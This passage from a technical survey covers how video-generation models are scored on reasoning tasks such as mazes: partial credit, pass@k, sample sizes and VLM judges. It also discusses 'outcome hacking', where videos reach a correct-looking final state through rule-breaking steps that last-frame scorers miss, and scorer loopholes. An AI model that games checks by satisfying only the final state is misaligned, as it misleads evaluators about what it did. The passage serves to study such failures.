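Partial credit separates a model that gets halfway from one that scrambles the picture, even when no model solves the task, and it shows which step failed. But a model with a higher average partial-credit score may solve fewer tasks. A model that always takes the right key to the wrong door would score 0.75 without solving any mazes, while one that solves half the mazes and never moves the dot in the rest would score 0.50.

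In VBVR-Pro, Xu and colleagues switched from adding the parts of the score to multiplying them for tasks with strict rules, such as not crossing walls, so that one violation lowers the whole score.

### The VBVR-Bench results

The main results of *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (VBVR) cover models current in late 2025 and early 2026. Half of the 100 tasks are in-domain, meaning VBVR also provides training items for them, and the other half are out-of-domain.

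| Who or what was tested | Overall | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.974 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Wan2.2 after training on VBVR | 0.685 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Sora 2 | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.523 |
| LTX-2.3 after training on VBVR | 0.516 | 0.580 | 0.453 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.480 | 0.531 | 0.429 |
| Runway Gen-4 Turbo | 0.403 | 0.392 | 0.414 |
| Wan2.2 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.369 | 0.408 | 0.330 |
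| LTX-2 | 0.313 | 0.329 | 0.297 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.273 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.262 |

The human score shows that the tasks are solvable and that the rules seldom mark down a correct answer. Low scores are harder to interpret. Unless a video with no reasoning in it would score zero, 0.273 doesn't mean that the weakest models can do about a quarter of what the benchmark tests.

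The simplest such video repeats the first frame for the whole clip. Like the text-only baseline for questions about clips, it shows how many points are available without the ability being tested. The results table doesn't include it. According to the paper, the movement rule in the key task is meant to stop such videos from getting partial credit, but the published rules for four other tasks have no similar safeguard. The scores below assume that the moving object starts far from its goal.

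| Task | Score of a motionless video | Where the marks come from |
|---|---|---|
| Take a key to the matching door | 0 | |
| Visit every blue block on a grid, then reach the goal | 0.10 | The video contains no diagonal moves |
| Cross a grid without touching obstacles | 0.55 | The start and goal keep their colours, and the video contains no collisions or jumps |
| Sort six shapes by type and size | About 0.58 | All the shapes survive unchanged, and some are in order by luck |
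| Follow arrows from one node to another | 0.65 | The start and goal keep their colours, and the video contains no jumps |

The sorting figure is an average over random starting positions and assumes two types of shape in two colours. Across the five tasks, the motionless video averages about 0.38. This is higher than the overall scores of five of the eight models tested without VBVR training, though only slightly higher than those of Wan2.2 and Kling 2.6. The five tasks were chosen for their multi-step rules and are not a representative sample of all 100, so the motionless video's average over all 100 could be much lower or somewhat higher.

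A failed attempt can score less than no attempt. In the obstacle task, a video scores zero if the start or goal cell changes colour. A weak model that smudges the goal while trying to move the object therefore scores lower than one that produces a still picture, so rankings may partly reflect how little each model changes the picture.

If the floor were known, readers could rescale the results. If it were 0.27, for example, Sora 2 would have covered 0.276 of the 0.704 points between the floor and the human score, or about 39%. Measuring the floor would take one run of the scorers on 500 repeated pictures, without generating any videos.

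The same models score lower on VBVR-Pro, with HunyuanVideo at 0.054, CogVideoX1.5 at 0.085 and Veo 3.1 at 0.309. Stricter scoring probably caused some of the drop, but the tasks also changed, so the figures do not show how much.

### Pass@k and repeated attempts

Video generators produce a different clip each time, so many studies give them several attempts at each item and report pass@k, the share of items solved at least once in k attempts. The measure comes from research on models that write code, such as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). One success in many attempts is useful there because a programmer can run each candidate program against tests and keep one that passes.

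If a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A tester who has already made n attempts at an item, c of them successful, can estimate pass@k for any smaller k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With two successes in eight attempts, the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. This uses all eight attempts instead of only the first four.

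Li and colleagues ran Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 up to eight times on each VIPER item, and a judge model graded the videos. The table compares their results with what the first formula predicts if every item is equally hard.

| Attempts | Veo 3.1, actual | Veo 3.1, predicted | Sora 2, actual | Sora 2, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | | 23.3% | |
| 4 | 34.3% | 60% | 46.1% | 65% |
| 8 | 43.2% | 84% | 58.6% | 88% |

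Some of the gap arises because VIPER's overall score averages six groups of tasks that differ in difficulty. Applying the formula to each group separately lowers the prediction for Veo 3.1 at eight attempts to 78%, still far above 43.2%. So even within a group, failures cluster on particular items.

Veo 3.1 must solve some items only occasionally, because its result at four attempts was 34.3%. If it solved about 44% of the items nearly half the time and never solved the rest, which would fit its results at one and eight attempts, the figure at four would be 40%.

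The results in TiViBench look similar. Wan2.2 solved 9.4% of the items in one attempt and 16.5% in five, whereas the prediction for five attempts at equally hard items is 39%. Chen and colleagues see the improvement as a sign of latent reasoning potential in open models. But guessing also raises pass@k, so the size of the rise is informative only when compared with guessing and with that prediction.

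The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. On VIPER's temporal tasks, which involve moving shapes to a target and zooming in and out without changing the scene, Veo 3.1 led Sora 2 by 22.2% to 10.4% with one attempt. With eight attempts, Sora 2 led by 58.9% to 37.4%.

Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors. If a scorer wrongly passes 5% of failed videos, independently each time, an item that the model never solves has a 34% chance of counting as solved within eight attempts. A program that overlooks wall crossings can inflate a maze score in the same way, since one wrongly passed video is enough for the maze to count as solved.

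### Choosing the right attempt

Pass@k measures how often a user could get a correct video from k attempts if they could recognise one. In best-of-N, the user generates N videos and keeps one. Perfect selection gives a success rate equal to pass@N, and random selection gives the success rate of a single attempt. For Veo 3.1 on VIPER with eight attempts, these rates are 43.2% and 20.3%.

A user can get closer to the upper limit when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In a maze, a program that has the wall positions can reject illegal routes without the solution. In a pattern puzzle where the model has to draw the missing piece, recognising the correct piece requires solving the puzzle. A benchmark scorer can pick the right video in both cases because it has the answer, but a user can do so only in the maze.

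Majority voting can be done without knowing the correct answer. Wiedemer and colleagues used it for visual analogies, in which the model sees how one object changes and has to change another in the same way. A judge model matched each generated object to one of three options, and the most common choice among the attempts became the answer. For analogies about reflections and rotations, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. Veo 3 usually reflected or rotated the object, but along the wrong axis, so more votes made the wrong answer more likely to be chosen. Pass@k would have risen on the same videos and hidden this consistent error.

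### How many items are enough

VBVR-Bench has five items per task, and the study generated one video per item for each model. If a model would solve half of all possible items of a task, there is a 37.5% chance that it solves at most one or at least four of the five, which would make the task look much harder or easier for it than it is. Five samples per task can be statistically robust, as the paper describes them, only for averages over many tasks.

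Averages are more reliable, though less so than the total of 500 items suggests. If each item were simply right or wrong and the results were independent, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.4 points in either direction. But items of the same task resemble each other, and a model that fails one will probably fail others. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of items by

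1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of items per task and ρ is the correlation between results within a task. With m = 5 and an invented ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 3. The 500 items then carry as much information as 167 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 7.6 points.

Partial-credit scores usually vary less than pass/fail scores, and testing two models on the same items cancels some of the noise. Sora 2's 6.6-point lead over Veo 3.1 is therefore probably real, but the 0.2-point gap between Wan2.2 and Kling 2.6 is too small to rank them.

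Scores for groups of tasks are even less reliable. In V-ReasonBench, Sora 2 came first in three of the four groups but scored only 26.7% in physical dynamics, compared with 36.7% for Hailuo-02 and Vidu-Q2. Luo and colleagues suggest that strengths in structured reasoning may not carry over to physics. However, the physics group has only 30 items, so these scores correspond to 8 and 11 solved items, and a score of about 30% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The group also counts for a quarter of the overall score, as much as the structured problem-solving group, which has 175 arithmetic, code, Sudoku and tic-tac-toe items. One physics item therefore affects the overall score about as much as six of those items.

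Repeated attempts at the same items show how consistent a model is on them, but those items may still be unusually easy or hard for it. Eight attempts at each of VIPER's 309 items take 2,472 videos. One attempt at each of 2,472 different items would take the same number of videos and measure the model's usual success rate much more precisely.

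## Scoring a generated video with another model as judge

Benchmarks with open-ended scenes use a VLM as the judge because a program cannot easily check these scenes the way it can track a dot through a maze. For example, sodium dropped into water containing phenolphthalein, an indicator for alkaline liquids, should fizz and turn the liquid red. A correct video could show this from any angle and in any beaker, so there is no reference path or picture to compare it with.

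### From frames to a score

Most judges work in roughly the same way:

1. A program takes still frames from the video at a fixed rate, such as one or four a second.
2. The judge receives these frames with the starting picture, the prompt and, if the item has one, a reference solution.
3. It also receives a rubric, a written list of what the video must and must not show.
4. It answers narrow questions based on the rubric, such as whether the dot passes through a wall, in a format that a program can read.
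5. A program converts the answers into numbers and combines them.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-5's verdicts on VIPER generally matched those of human experts more than 90% of the time with a rubric, but only about 60% of the time without it. The first of the rubric's three levels explains the job and tells GPT-5 to write out its analysis before its verdict. The second introduces the domain, such as spatial reasoning, and the third lists the constraints of the task.

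Both figures need to be compared with the accuracy of a judge that fails every video. Sora 2, the best model on VIPER, passed only 23.3% of the items, so such a judge would be correct on about 77% of Sora 2's videos and even more of the other models'. If the videos in the human check failed at similar rates, GPT-5 without the rubric did worse than this judge, and GPT-5 with the rubric did about 13 points better.

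### A checklist for every prompt

*RULER-Bench* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) divides the grading into small questions. It has 622 prompts in 40 tasks, with about ten questions for each prompt. GPT-5 wrote the questions from the prompt, the starting picture (if any) and a note explaining the expected result, and people then checked and revised them. In tasks about games, language models often wrote notes with the wrong strategy, so people wrote those notes and supplied a picture of the correct final state.

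The questions fall under four headings. For a prompt to add water to the left arm of a U-shaped tube, an "instruction following" question would be whether water goes into the left arm, and a "rule coherence" question would be whether the water ends up level in both arms. The other two headings cover whether things that should stay the same do so, and whether the picture is clear and stable. OpenAI's o3 answers each question with "good", "medium" or "bad", worth 100, 50 and 0 points.

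The overall score weights the four headings equally, so half of it depends on appearance. Veo 3.1 scored 70.2 overall but only 48.9 on rule coherence, which is the more relevant score for reasoning.

To check the judge, people answered 813 of the questions about 80 generated videos. o3 agreed with them on 85% of the questions, GPT-5 on 80%, and seven other models on between 67% and 76%. The 85% covers all four headings combined, and questions about picture quality are probably easier to agree on than questions about physics or chemistry.

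A judge that gives the most common answer too often can also agree with people on most questions without being good at telling better videos from worse ones. ByteDance's Doubao came third of the nine judges by agreement (76%), but its answers had the weakest rank correlation with people's, 0.48 compared with 0.80 for o3. Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores put things in the same order.

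### Separating the watching from the grading

A question such as "Does the liquid turn red?" hints at the expected answer. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this problem by splitting the scoring into two stages. Each of its 436 items has a starting picture, an action and five to seven questions with reference answers. In the first stage, the open model Qwen3.5-27B watches the video at four frames a second and answers the questions. In the second, a language model compares each answer with the reference and marks it right or wrong.

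If the prompt asks for an apple to drop from a branch, one question might be which way the apple moves. The first model has to answer "down" or "up" from the video, because the reference is available only in the second stage. The split also makes errors easier to trace, since anyone can check the first model's answer to see whether it misread the video or the second model compared the answer with the reference incorrectly.

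But the first model can still guess from what usually happens. It might answer "down" for a video in which the apple floats upwards, because apples normally fall, and the bad video would get marks. As with questions about clips, a benchmark builder can test for this by asking the questions without the video, or with a video that shows the wrong event.

### Looking again at suspicious moments

The judge in VGI-Bench has to catch brief violations without examining every frame. He, Wei and colleagues run Gemini 3 Flash over each video in two passes. The first pass uses two frames a second and rates the video's progress towards the goal as failed (0), partial (0.5) or complete (1).

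In the second pass, the judge checks whether the video follows the rules. It receives frames sampled at four per second, in windows of ten that overlap by one frame. For each window, it describes any violations and lists frames that need a closer look. A program then samples the video around those frames at eight per second, and the judge checks again. The instructions forbid it to guess what happened between two frames, so if it suspects something, it must list the frames on either side.

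Finally, the model receives only the written comments. It merges reports of the same event and counts the violations of each rule. A rule with x violations scores 1/(x + 1). The final score is the average over the rules multiplied by the rating from the first pass. One appendix gives different settings for the second pass (two frames a second and windows of eight), so the exact set-up is unclear.

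Sampling an eight-second video of the 9×9 maze at four frames a second gives 32 frames in four windows. If the route takes 40 moves, the dot travels 1.25 cells between sampled frames, so a dot that cuts through a wall might be in one corridor in one frame and in another corridor in the next. At eight frames a second it still travels about 0.6 cells between frames, and it may be on the wall only between two of them. VGI-Bench also includes easier mazes, such as 4×4 and 5×5 grids, where the dot or car can move more slowly.

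The progress rating can affect the score more than the number of violations. Suppose a car drives correctly through half the maze, then crosses two walls and stops on the goal. If the judge counts two violations of the wall rule and none of the other four, the rules score is (4 + 1/3)/5, or 0.87. But none of the three progress ratings fits this video. "Complete" requires the car to stay on the corridor floor, "partial" describes a car that does not reach the goal, and "failed" describes one that goes through walls immediately or heads the wrong way. The video scores 0.87 if the judge rates it complete, 0.43 if partial and 0 if failed.

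### Agreement on single videos

To validate this judge, He, Wei and colleagues had two of four annotators rank each set of three videos, which different models had generated for the same item. They split the rankings into pairs and removed any that the two annotators disagreed on or that led to circular rankings, which left more than 1,100 pairs. The removed pairs were probably the hard ones, so the judge would likely agree with people less often on an unfiltered set.

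They report two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the video people preferred, with differences below 0.05 counted as ties. AUC, the area under a curve used to assess classifiers, needs no such threshold. It is based on the judge's score for the first video in each pair minus its score for the second. AUC is the chance that this difference is larger for a randomly chosen pair in which people preferred the first video than for one in which they preferred the second. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and one whose scores carry no information has 0.5.

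In an invented example with six pairs, people preferred the first video in three pairs, where the judge's score differences are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. They preferred the second video in the other three, where the differences are −0.5, 0 and 0.3. When each of the first three differences is compared with each of the last three, the first is larger in six of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. The pairwise accuracy is only 50%, because the judge picked the wrong video in two pairs and scored a third as a tie.

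The table shows the results for the VGI-Bench judge and for variations on it.

| Judge | AUC | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full method | 0.803 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the closer second look | 0.772 | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without the sliding window | 0.753 | 68.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, full method | 0.690 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, full method | 0.624 | 59.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full method | 0.478 | 47.9% |

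The choice of judge model made more difference than either part of the method. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the same rubrics and frames as Gemini but scored 0.478, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With about 1,100 pairs, a judge that guessed could easily get that score, so Haiku's scores contained no usable information about which video people preferred. The same model agreed with people on 67% of the checklist questions in RULER-Bench, which again shows that a percentage of matching answers means little without a baseline.

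Even the best judge here disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs, which seriously limits its use for picking the best of several attempts or finding out which particular mazes a model solved.

### Agreement on rankings of models

Judges look much better when researchers compare rankings of models, because averaging a score over hundreds of videos partly cancels random errors. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random quarter of videos. A model that really passes 60% of items would appear to pass 55%, and one that really passes 30% would appear to pass 40%. The gap would shrink by half, but the order would stay the same.

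For WorldReasonBench, fifteen annotators rated about 1,400 videos from eleven video generators on reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal. Wu, Cui and colleagues turned the ratings into about 6,000 preferences between pairs of videos, then asked vision-language models to judge which video in each pair was better. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with people on 63% to 74% of the pairs. One judge's accuracy was 89.1% when the human ratings were more than 1.5 points apart and 47.5% when they were at most 0.5 apart.

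The researchers used the human preferences to calculate a rating for each entrant, similar to a chess Elo rating. The ranking from their two-stage method had a correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking. The ranking from a judge that compared pairs of videos directly had a correlation of 0.804, although the ranks printed in the paper give 0.76.

These correlations depend partly on which models are compared. People ranked all six commercial models above all five open ones. A ranking that separated these two groups correctly but was random within each would have an average correlation of 0.75. The direct judge therefore added little beyond separating the groups, while the two-stage method also ordered the models within them fairly well. The two-stage method's advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because its scoring formula uses a weight that gave the highest correlation on these same eleven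 models. The human ratings also give 30% of the weight to how the video looks, so a judge that matched them perfectly would not be measuring reasoning alone.

VBVR-Bench's validation is also of this kind, although its scorers are programs that follow fixed rules. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* compares nine models by how often people preferred their videos to those of other models, and by how often the programs scored them higher. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.9. With nine models, a scorer could swap four adjacent pairs in the ranking (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) and still reach 0.93. The result is good evidence that the programs put models in roughly the order people would, but much weaker evidence that they score any single video correctly. The programs could reach this correlation even with the flaw in the printed rule, which gives full marks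 for taking the wrong key to the matching door.

### What changes a verdict that should not

Averaging over more videos removes a judge's random errors, but not a consistent preference for one model's style or clip length. WorldReasonBench tested two versions of Sora 2, which produced eight-second and twelve-second clips. People ranked them fifth and sixth, but the judge that compared pairs of videos directly ranked them first and second. Wu, Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge always seeing eight frames per video. Eight frames from a longer clip show more events, which the judge seems to have taken as a sign of better reasoning. People, however, noticed that the motion in Seedance 2.0's videos was smoother and more realistic.

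The sampling rate also affects scores. On VIPER, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 passed 28.2% and 28.0% of items when GPT-5 received one frame every two seconds, but 15.4% and 21.9% when it received two frames every second. Most of this drop is legitimate, because more frames reveal more violations. But when the rate rose from one frame a second to two, the share of Sora 2's videos that reached the goal at some point fell from 51.8% to 48.5%. Adding frames should not lower this share, so part of the change is probably inconsistency in the judge.

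Two studies from November 2026 test such effects under controlled conditions. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses runs from a simple grid world in which a character opens doors, avoids hazards and looks for a goal. The simulator determines whether each run succeeded. For each successful run, the researchers made a matching failure by changing something in the world and replaying the same actions. A reliable judge should pass the original run and fail the altered one. It should also give the same verdict whether the frames are shown as separate pictures or in one storyboard.

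| Judge | Successful runs passed, storyboard | Successful runs passed, separate pictures | Both runs judged correctly, storyboard | Both runs judged correctly, separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o's verdicts depended heavily on the layout. GPT-5.4's did not change at all, but only because it marked nearly every run as a failure. Qwen3-32B passed every run shown as a storyboard, including those that had failed. Consistency therefore does not show that a judge is accurate unless it also judges both members of a pair correctly.

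Nearly all these percentages are multiples of 1/18, which suggests that each judge saw about 18 pairs, too few for precise estimates. Across all ten judges, an average of 16% of pairs were judged correctly with storyboards and 34% with separate pictures, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the prompts for the two layouts also differed. None of 180 comparisons involving frame order, added noise or visual style was significant after correction for the number of tests. The study shows that particular judges can fail badly, but not that layout matters in general.

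In a larger test with 432 pairs, where the judges also received a reference, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 32% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9%. Tossing a coin for each run would get 25% on average. In another test with 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 judged 47% correctly from pictures and 77% when it received the state of the world as text. Many of its errors therefore came from misreading the pictures, but it still misjudged almost a quarter of the pairs from text. Generated videos may be harder to judge than these clean pictures because they add blurred edges and objects that change shape. Newer models may do better.

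The other study, *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026), tests models that check whether a written statement agrees with a video. It does not use generated videos, but one of its tasks, the cup game, shows the problem clearly. A false account of where the ball went can put the ball under the wrong cup at the start, or it can start and end correctly and be wrong only in the middle. In the model and task combinations that met the study's criteria, models scored the true account above the first kind of false account 85% to 96% of the time. They scored it above the second kind 46% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

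Similarly, the dot in a maze video may start and finish in the right places but cross a wall halfway. A judge may miss this error even if its scores agreed with human ratings in a check made up mostly of videos with obvious faults.

Weng and Huang then made pairs of clips with the same first and last frames. For both clips in a pair, the models chose between the same two accounts, each true of one clip. Guessing gets both clips right 25% of the time. When four open models had to answer immediately, they got both right in only 2% to 9% of pairs, mostly because they gave the same answer twice. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 100%, GLM-4.5V 90% and InternVL3.5-38B 70%, while Molmo2-8B stayed at 25%. When the models received the position after every move as text, all four were always right, even without written reasoning. A text list of the moves alone did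 not help, so the models failed in immediate answers because they could not work out the result of each move.

Written reasoning helped less on 400 natural videos, where the models first had to find the event in question, and it brought no significant gain for any of the four models. When the false statement denied that the event had happened, reasoning lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL. The models often overlooked the event, reasoned that it never happened, and chose the denial.

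The same experiments show that a judge chosen with the wrong test makes more mistakes. InternVL was best at rejecting denials when it answered immediately, with 86.5% correct, but it still got 74.6% without any video. When the false statements instead got a detail wrong, the model chosen for rejecting denials was right 54.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a model chosen on mistakes of that kind. Of 100 wrong answers that another model actually gave about these videos, 73 had a wrong detail and only 3 denied the event. Weng and Huang recommend testing a judge on the kind of errors it will face, which for generated mazes would include brief wall crossings as well as videos that become incoherent.

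### Fixed rules and judge models compared

The main argument for fixed rules is that their scores are repeatable. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* argues that a program also does not invent events, and that it shows on which criterion a video lost marks. A program's mistakes are repeatable too, so anyone who finds that a rule ignores walls can correct it and rescore every model's videos. A judge model's mistakes are harder to correct, because a prompt change that fixes one verdict may alter others. Replacing the judge with a newer model means grading all the old videos again, and earlier scores are no longer comparable.

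A judge also costs more to run. The VGI-Bench judge needs at least six VLM calls for an eight-second clip: one to rate progress, four for the windows and one to merge the comments.

But rules work only where a program can check the answer. One WorldReasonBench question is how the objects in a picture would change over a week, and another is what happens when someone quickly pulls away a tablecloth. No program can list all the acceptable videos, so a benchmark scored only by rules has to leave such questions out. It may then fail to test the everyday physical and social knowledge that video models are most likely to have learned from real footage.

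Judges can grade these scenes, but not all equally well. In the VGI-Bench validation, the judge agreed with people most on structured puzzles (AUC 0.851), less on tasks that involve handling objects (0.783), and less still on tasks that depend on how things connect or enclose each other (0.731). The judge was therefore most reliable on puzzles with explicit rules, many of which a program could also check, and less reliable on physical scenes, where the only obvious alternative is human graders.

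For some tasks, a VLM can read the answer from the frames and a program can check whether it is correct. V-ReasonBench does this for Sudoku, where the VLM reads the digits and a program compares them with the known solution. The VLM can still misread a digit, but a person can check its reading against the picture in a few seconds.

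## Checking the steps as well as the final answer

While designing V-ReasonBench, Luo and colleagues came across a video in which a mouse in a maze reaches the cheese by going through solid walls. Another video shows a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that transfers a knock from one end to the other. The balls finish in the right positions, but the row stays still when it should transfer the motion. A scorer that looks only at the last frame would pass both videos.

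*Beyond the Last Frame* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the VIPER paper, uses the term "outcome hacking" for cases where a video reaches a correct-looking final state through invalid steps. The term does not imply that the model intends to cheat.

A correct last frame is stronger evidence of reasoning in some tasks than in others. The first frame of a maze already shows the goal, so a model can draw the dot there without finding a route. In an arithmetic problem, the model has to work out the final number, so a correct last frame is better evidence that it solved the problem.

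### How often the steps are wrong

Li and colleagues took 50 items from earlier benchmarks and had Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 make one video for each. Veo 3.1 scored 66% and Sora 2 scored 70% when judged by the last frame, but they scored 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. More than half of each model's apparent successes therefore failed the stricter check. Their ranking also reversed, but they were only two or three videos apart each time.

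The researchers picked these items because the process matters in them, as in maths problems and path tracking, so the gap would probably be smaller on a typical mix of tasks. It is still large across all 309 VIPER items, where the researchers compared how many videos reach the goal in some frame with how many also obey the rules throughout.

| Model | Reaches the goal | Also obeys the rules | Difference | Share of goal-reaching videos that break a rule |
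|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% | 23.7 points | 50% |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% | 35.8 points | 64% |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% | 24.0 points | 56% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 41.1% | 9.5% | 31.6 points | 77% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% | 19.4 points | 71% |
| Wan2.2 | 26.6% | 7.7% | 18.9 points | 71% |

The paper calls the difference the hacking rate and names Veo 3.1 as the worst case. (It gives 27.9 for Wan2.2, which does not match its other two figures for that model.) But a model that seldom reaches the goal cannot have a high hacking rate, however bad its steps are. The last column avoids this problem. Seedance 1.5 does worst in that column, and Veo 3.1 is in the middle.

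Rule-breaking seems to become more common when a task is too long for the clip. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) tested two open models on mazes where an elf must reach a gift without stepping into a lake. With a program choosing the most promising of many attempts, Wan2.2 reliably solved routes of up to nine moves but fewer than 10% of those with 13 or more. On 4×4 mazes, the elf followed a sensible route but did not finish in 63.5% of the model's failures, and broke a rule in 32.5%. On 10×10 mazes, rule violations were the most common failure. In one video, the gift jumps to a cell next to the elf. In another, a second elf appears near the gift and reaches it while the original stays behind.

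Newman and colleagues interpret this as the model breaking the rules to reach the goal in the prompt. Length also seems to be part of the problem. When they let the model solve the maze in pieces, using the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next, success on routes of 10 to 13 moves rose from 16.4% to 67.3%, with up to three times as much computation. But length cannot explain everything, because even on the small 4×4 mazes, 77.5% of HunyuanVideo-1.5's failures were rule violations. Newman and colleagues suspect that this is because their version of the model denoises in 8 steps instead of 40, though the two models differ in other ways too.

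### A rule for every sampled frame

VIPER's measure is called Process-outcome Consistency, or POC@r, where r is the number of frames per second that the judge model receives. A video passes if at least one sampled frame shows the target and every sampled frame obeys the constraints. With V for the set of sampled frames, t for the target and c for the constraints, this is

OC@r = 1 if ∃ f ∈ V such that f satisfies t, otherwise 0

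PC@r = 1 if ∀ f ∈ V, f satisfies c, otherwise 0

POC@r = OC@r ∧ PC@r

OC stands for outcome consistency and PC for process consistency. The sign ∃ means "there is at least one", ∀ means "for every", and ∧ means "and".

An eight-second video of the 9×9 maze, at one frame a second, gives eight frames to check. The target is the dot on the goal, and the constraints are that the dot stays in the corridors and that the walls and goal do not change. If all eight frames meet the constraints and the dot is on the goal in the last one, OC and PC are both 1 and the video passes. If the dot is on a wall in the fifth frame, PC is 0 and the video fails, even if the dot reaches the goal. Unlike a last-frame rule, POC also passes a video in which the dot reaches the goal and then moves away along the corridors, because the dot has to be on the goal in only one frame.

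The formula checks each frame separately, but some rules are about the change from one frame to the next. A dot that jumps between corridors is in a legal position in every frame. The judge is given the frames together and may detect the jump, but the formula doesn't require it to. For a maze, a program could also test whether the dot had time to travel legally between its positions in each pair of consecutive sampled frames. Suppose the dot moves about five cells a second, and two frames a second apart show it on opposite sides of the same wall. If the legal way round takes 14 moves, the dot must have broken a rule, even if no frame shows it inside the wall. A test for long jumps alone would miss this, because the two cells are next to each other.

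Another solution is to design the task so that each step leaves a visible mark. In VIPER's own maze task, the model draws a red line from start to goal instead of moving a dot. If the line crosses a wall, the crossing stays visible until the end of the video unless the model redraws the line.

Luo and colleagues go further in this direction. They doubt that a judge model can reliably follow the order of events, so they prefer tasks in which any error along the way must lead to a wrong final state. Few tasks meet that standard. In one of theirs, the video must show whether a block on a slope stays put or slides down, and the block could slide in a physically impossible way and still end up in the right place. The V-ReasonBench scores agreed with people's pass/fail decisions in about 97% of cases, but those people also judged only the final frame, so the agreement does not show that the scores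 catch errors in the steps.

### How the frame rate changes the score

A check of sampled frames can miss a brief violation. If r evenly spaced frames are sampled each second, a violation that lasts d seconds and starts at a random moment appears in at least one of them with probability d × r, up to 1. A wall crossing visible for 0.3 seconds therefore has a 30% chance of appearing in a sample taken once a second.

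| Violation visible for | 0.5 frames a second | 1 frame a second | 2 frames a second | 4 frames a second | 8 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.3 seconds | 15% | 30% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 second | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row is realistic for a 9×9 maze. If the route takes 40 moves in eight seconds, each move lasts 0.2 seconds, and the dot may overlap a wall for only half of that. Repeated violations are easier to catch. If the dot crosses walls three separate times for 0.3 seconds each, there is a 66% chance that sampling one frame a second captures at least one crossing. These figures assume that the judge recognises a violation when a frame shows it, which judge models often fail to do.

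Veo 3.1's score on VIPER falls from 28.2% when its videos are sampled at 0.5 frames a second to 20.3% at one frame a second and 15.4% at two. Nearly all of this drop comes from videos that break the constraints. The share that obey them in every sampled frame falls from 33.7% to 21.8% to 16.5%, while the share that reach the goal falls by less than three points. Sora 2's score drops less. The two models are almost level at the lowest sampling rate, but Sora 2 leads by 6.5 points at the highest. One possible reason is that Veo's violations are briefer, so sparse sampling misses more of them.

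Li and colleagues use one frame a second as a compromise between strictness and cost. Veo's score was still falling at two frames a second, so the true share of its videos that are fully valid could be well below 15.4%. A POC score can't be interpreted without its frame rate, and scores at different frame rates are not comparable.

### Partial credit for the process

POC gives zero both to a video whose dot follows half the route correctly and to one that turns into noise. VGI-Bench gives partial credit: it multiplies its completion rating by a rubric score, which applies the 1/(x + 1) penalty for x violations of a rule. The maze checklist in He and colleagues has five rules: the layout stays the same, the car does not pass through walls, it moves continuously, it turns at junctions, and it comes to a full stop on the goal.

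The table compares the scoring methods on three invented maze videos. It assumes that a sampled frame shows the wall crossing and that the VGI-Bench judge counts the crossing only under the wall rule, still rating the video complete. The strict rate counts a video only if both its ratings are perfect.

| Video | Last frame | POC | VGI-Bench score | VGI-Bench strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal route to the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
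| One wall crossing, then the goal | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Legal route that stops halfway | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The car that drives through a wall scores (4 + 1/2)/5, or 0.90, twice the score of the car that obeys the rules but doesn't finish. Ten crossings would lower the score only to (4 + 1/11)/5, or 0.82, and the wall rule alone can't lower it below 0.80. The main safeguard is the completion rating, but the judge bases it on two frames a second, so a 0.1-second crossing appears in those frames only 20% of the time.

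A model that changes little breaks few rules, but multiplying the rubric score by the completion rating does remove most of that advantage. HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Runway's Gen-4.5 have almost the same average rubric score, 61.8 and 61.9, but their completion ratings average 29.0 and 54.1.

It also produces scores much higher than the share of correct videos. Seedance 2.0's overall score is 51.0, but its strict rate is 14.0%. Gen-4.5 scores 22.9 on structured puzzles, the group that includes mazes, although none of its videos there are fully correct.

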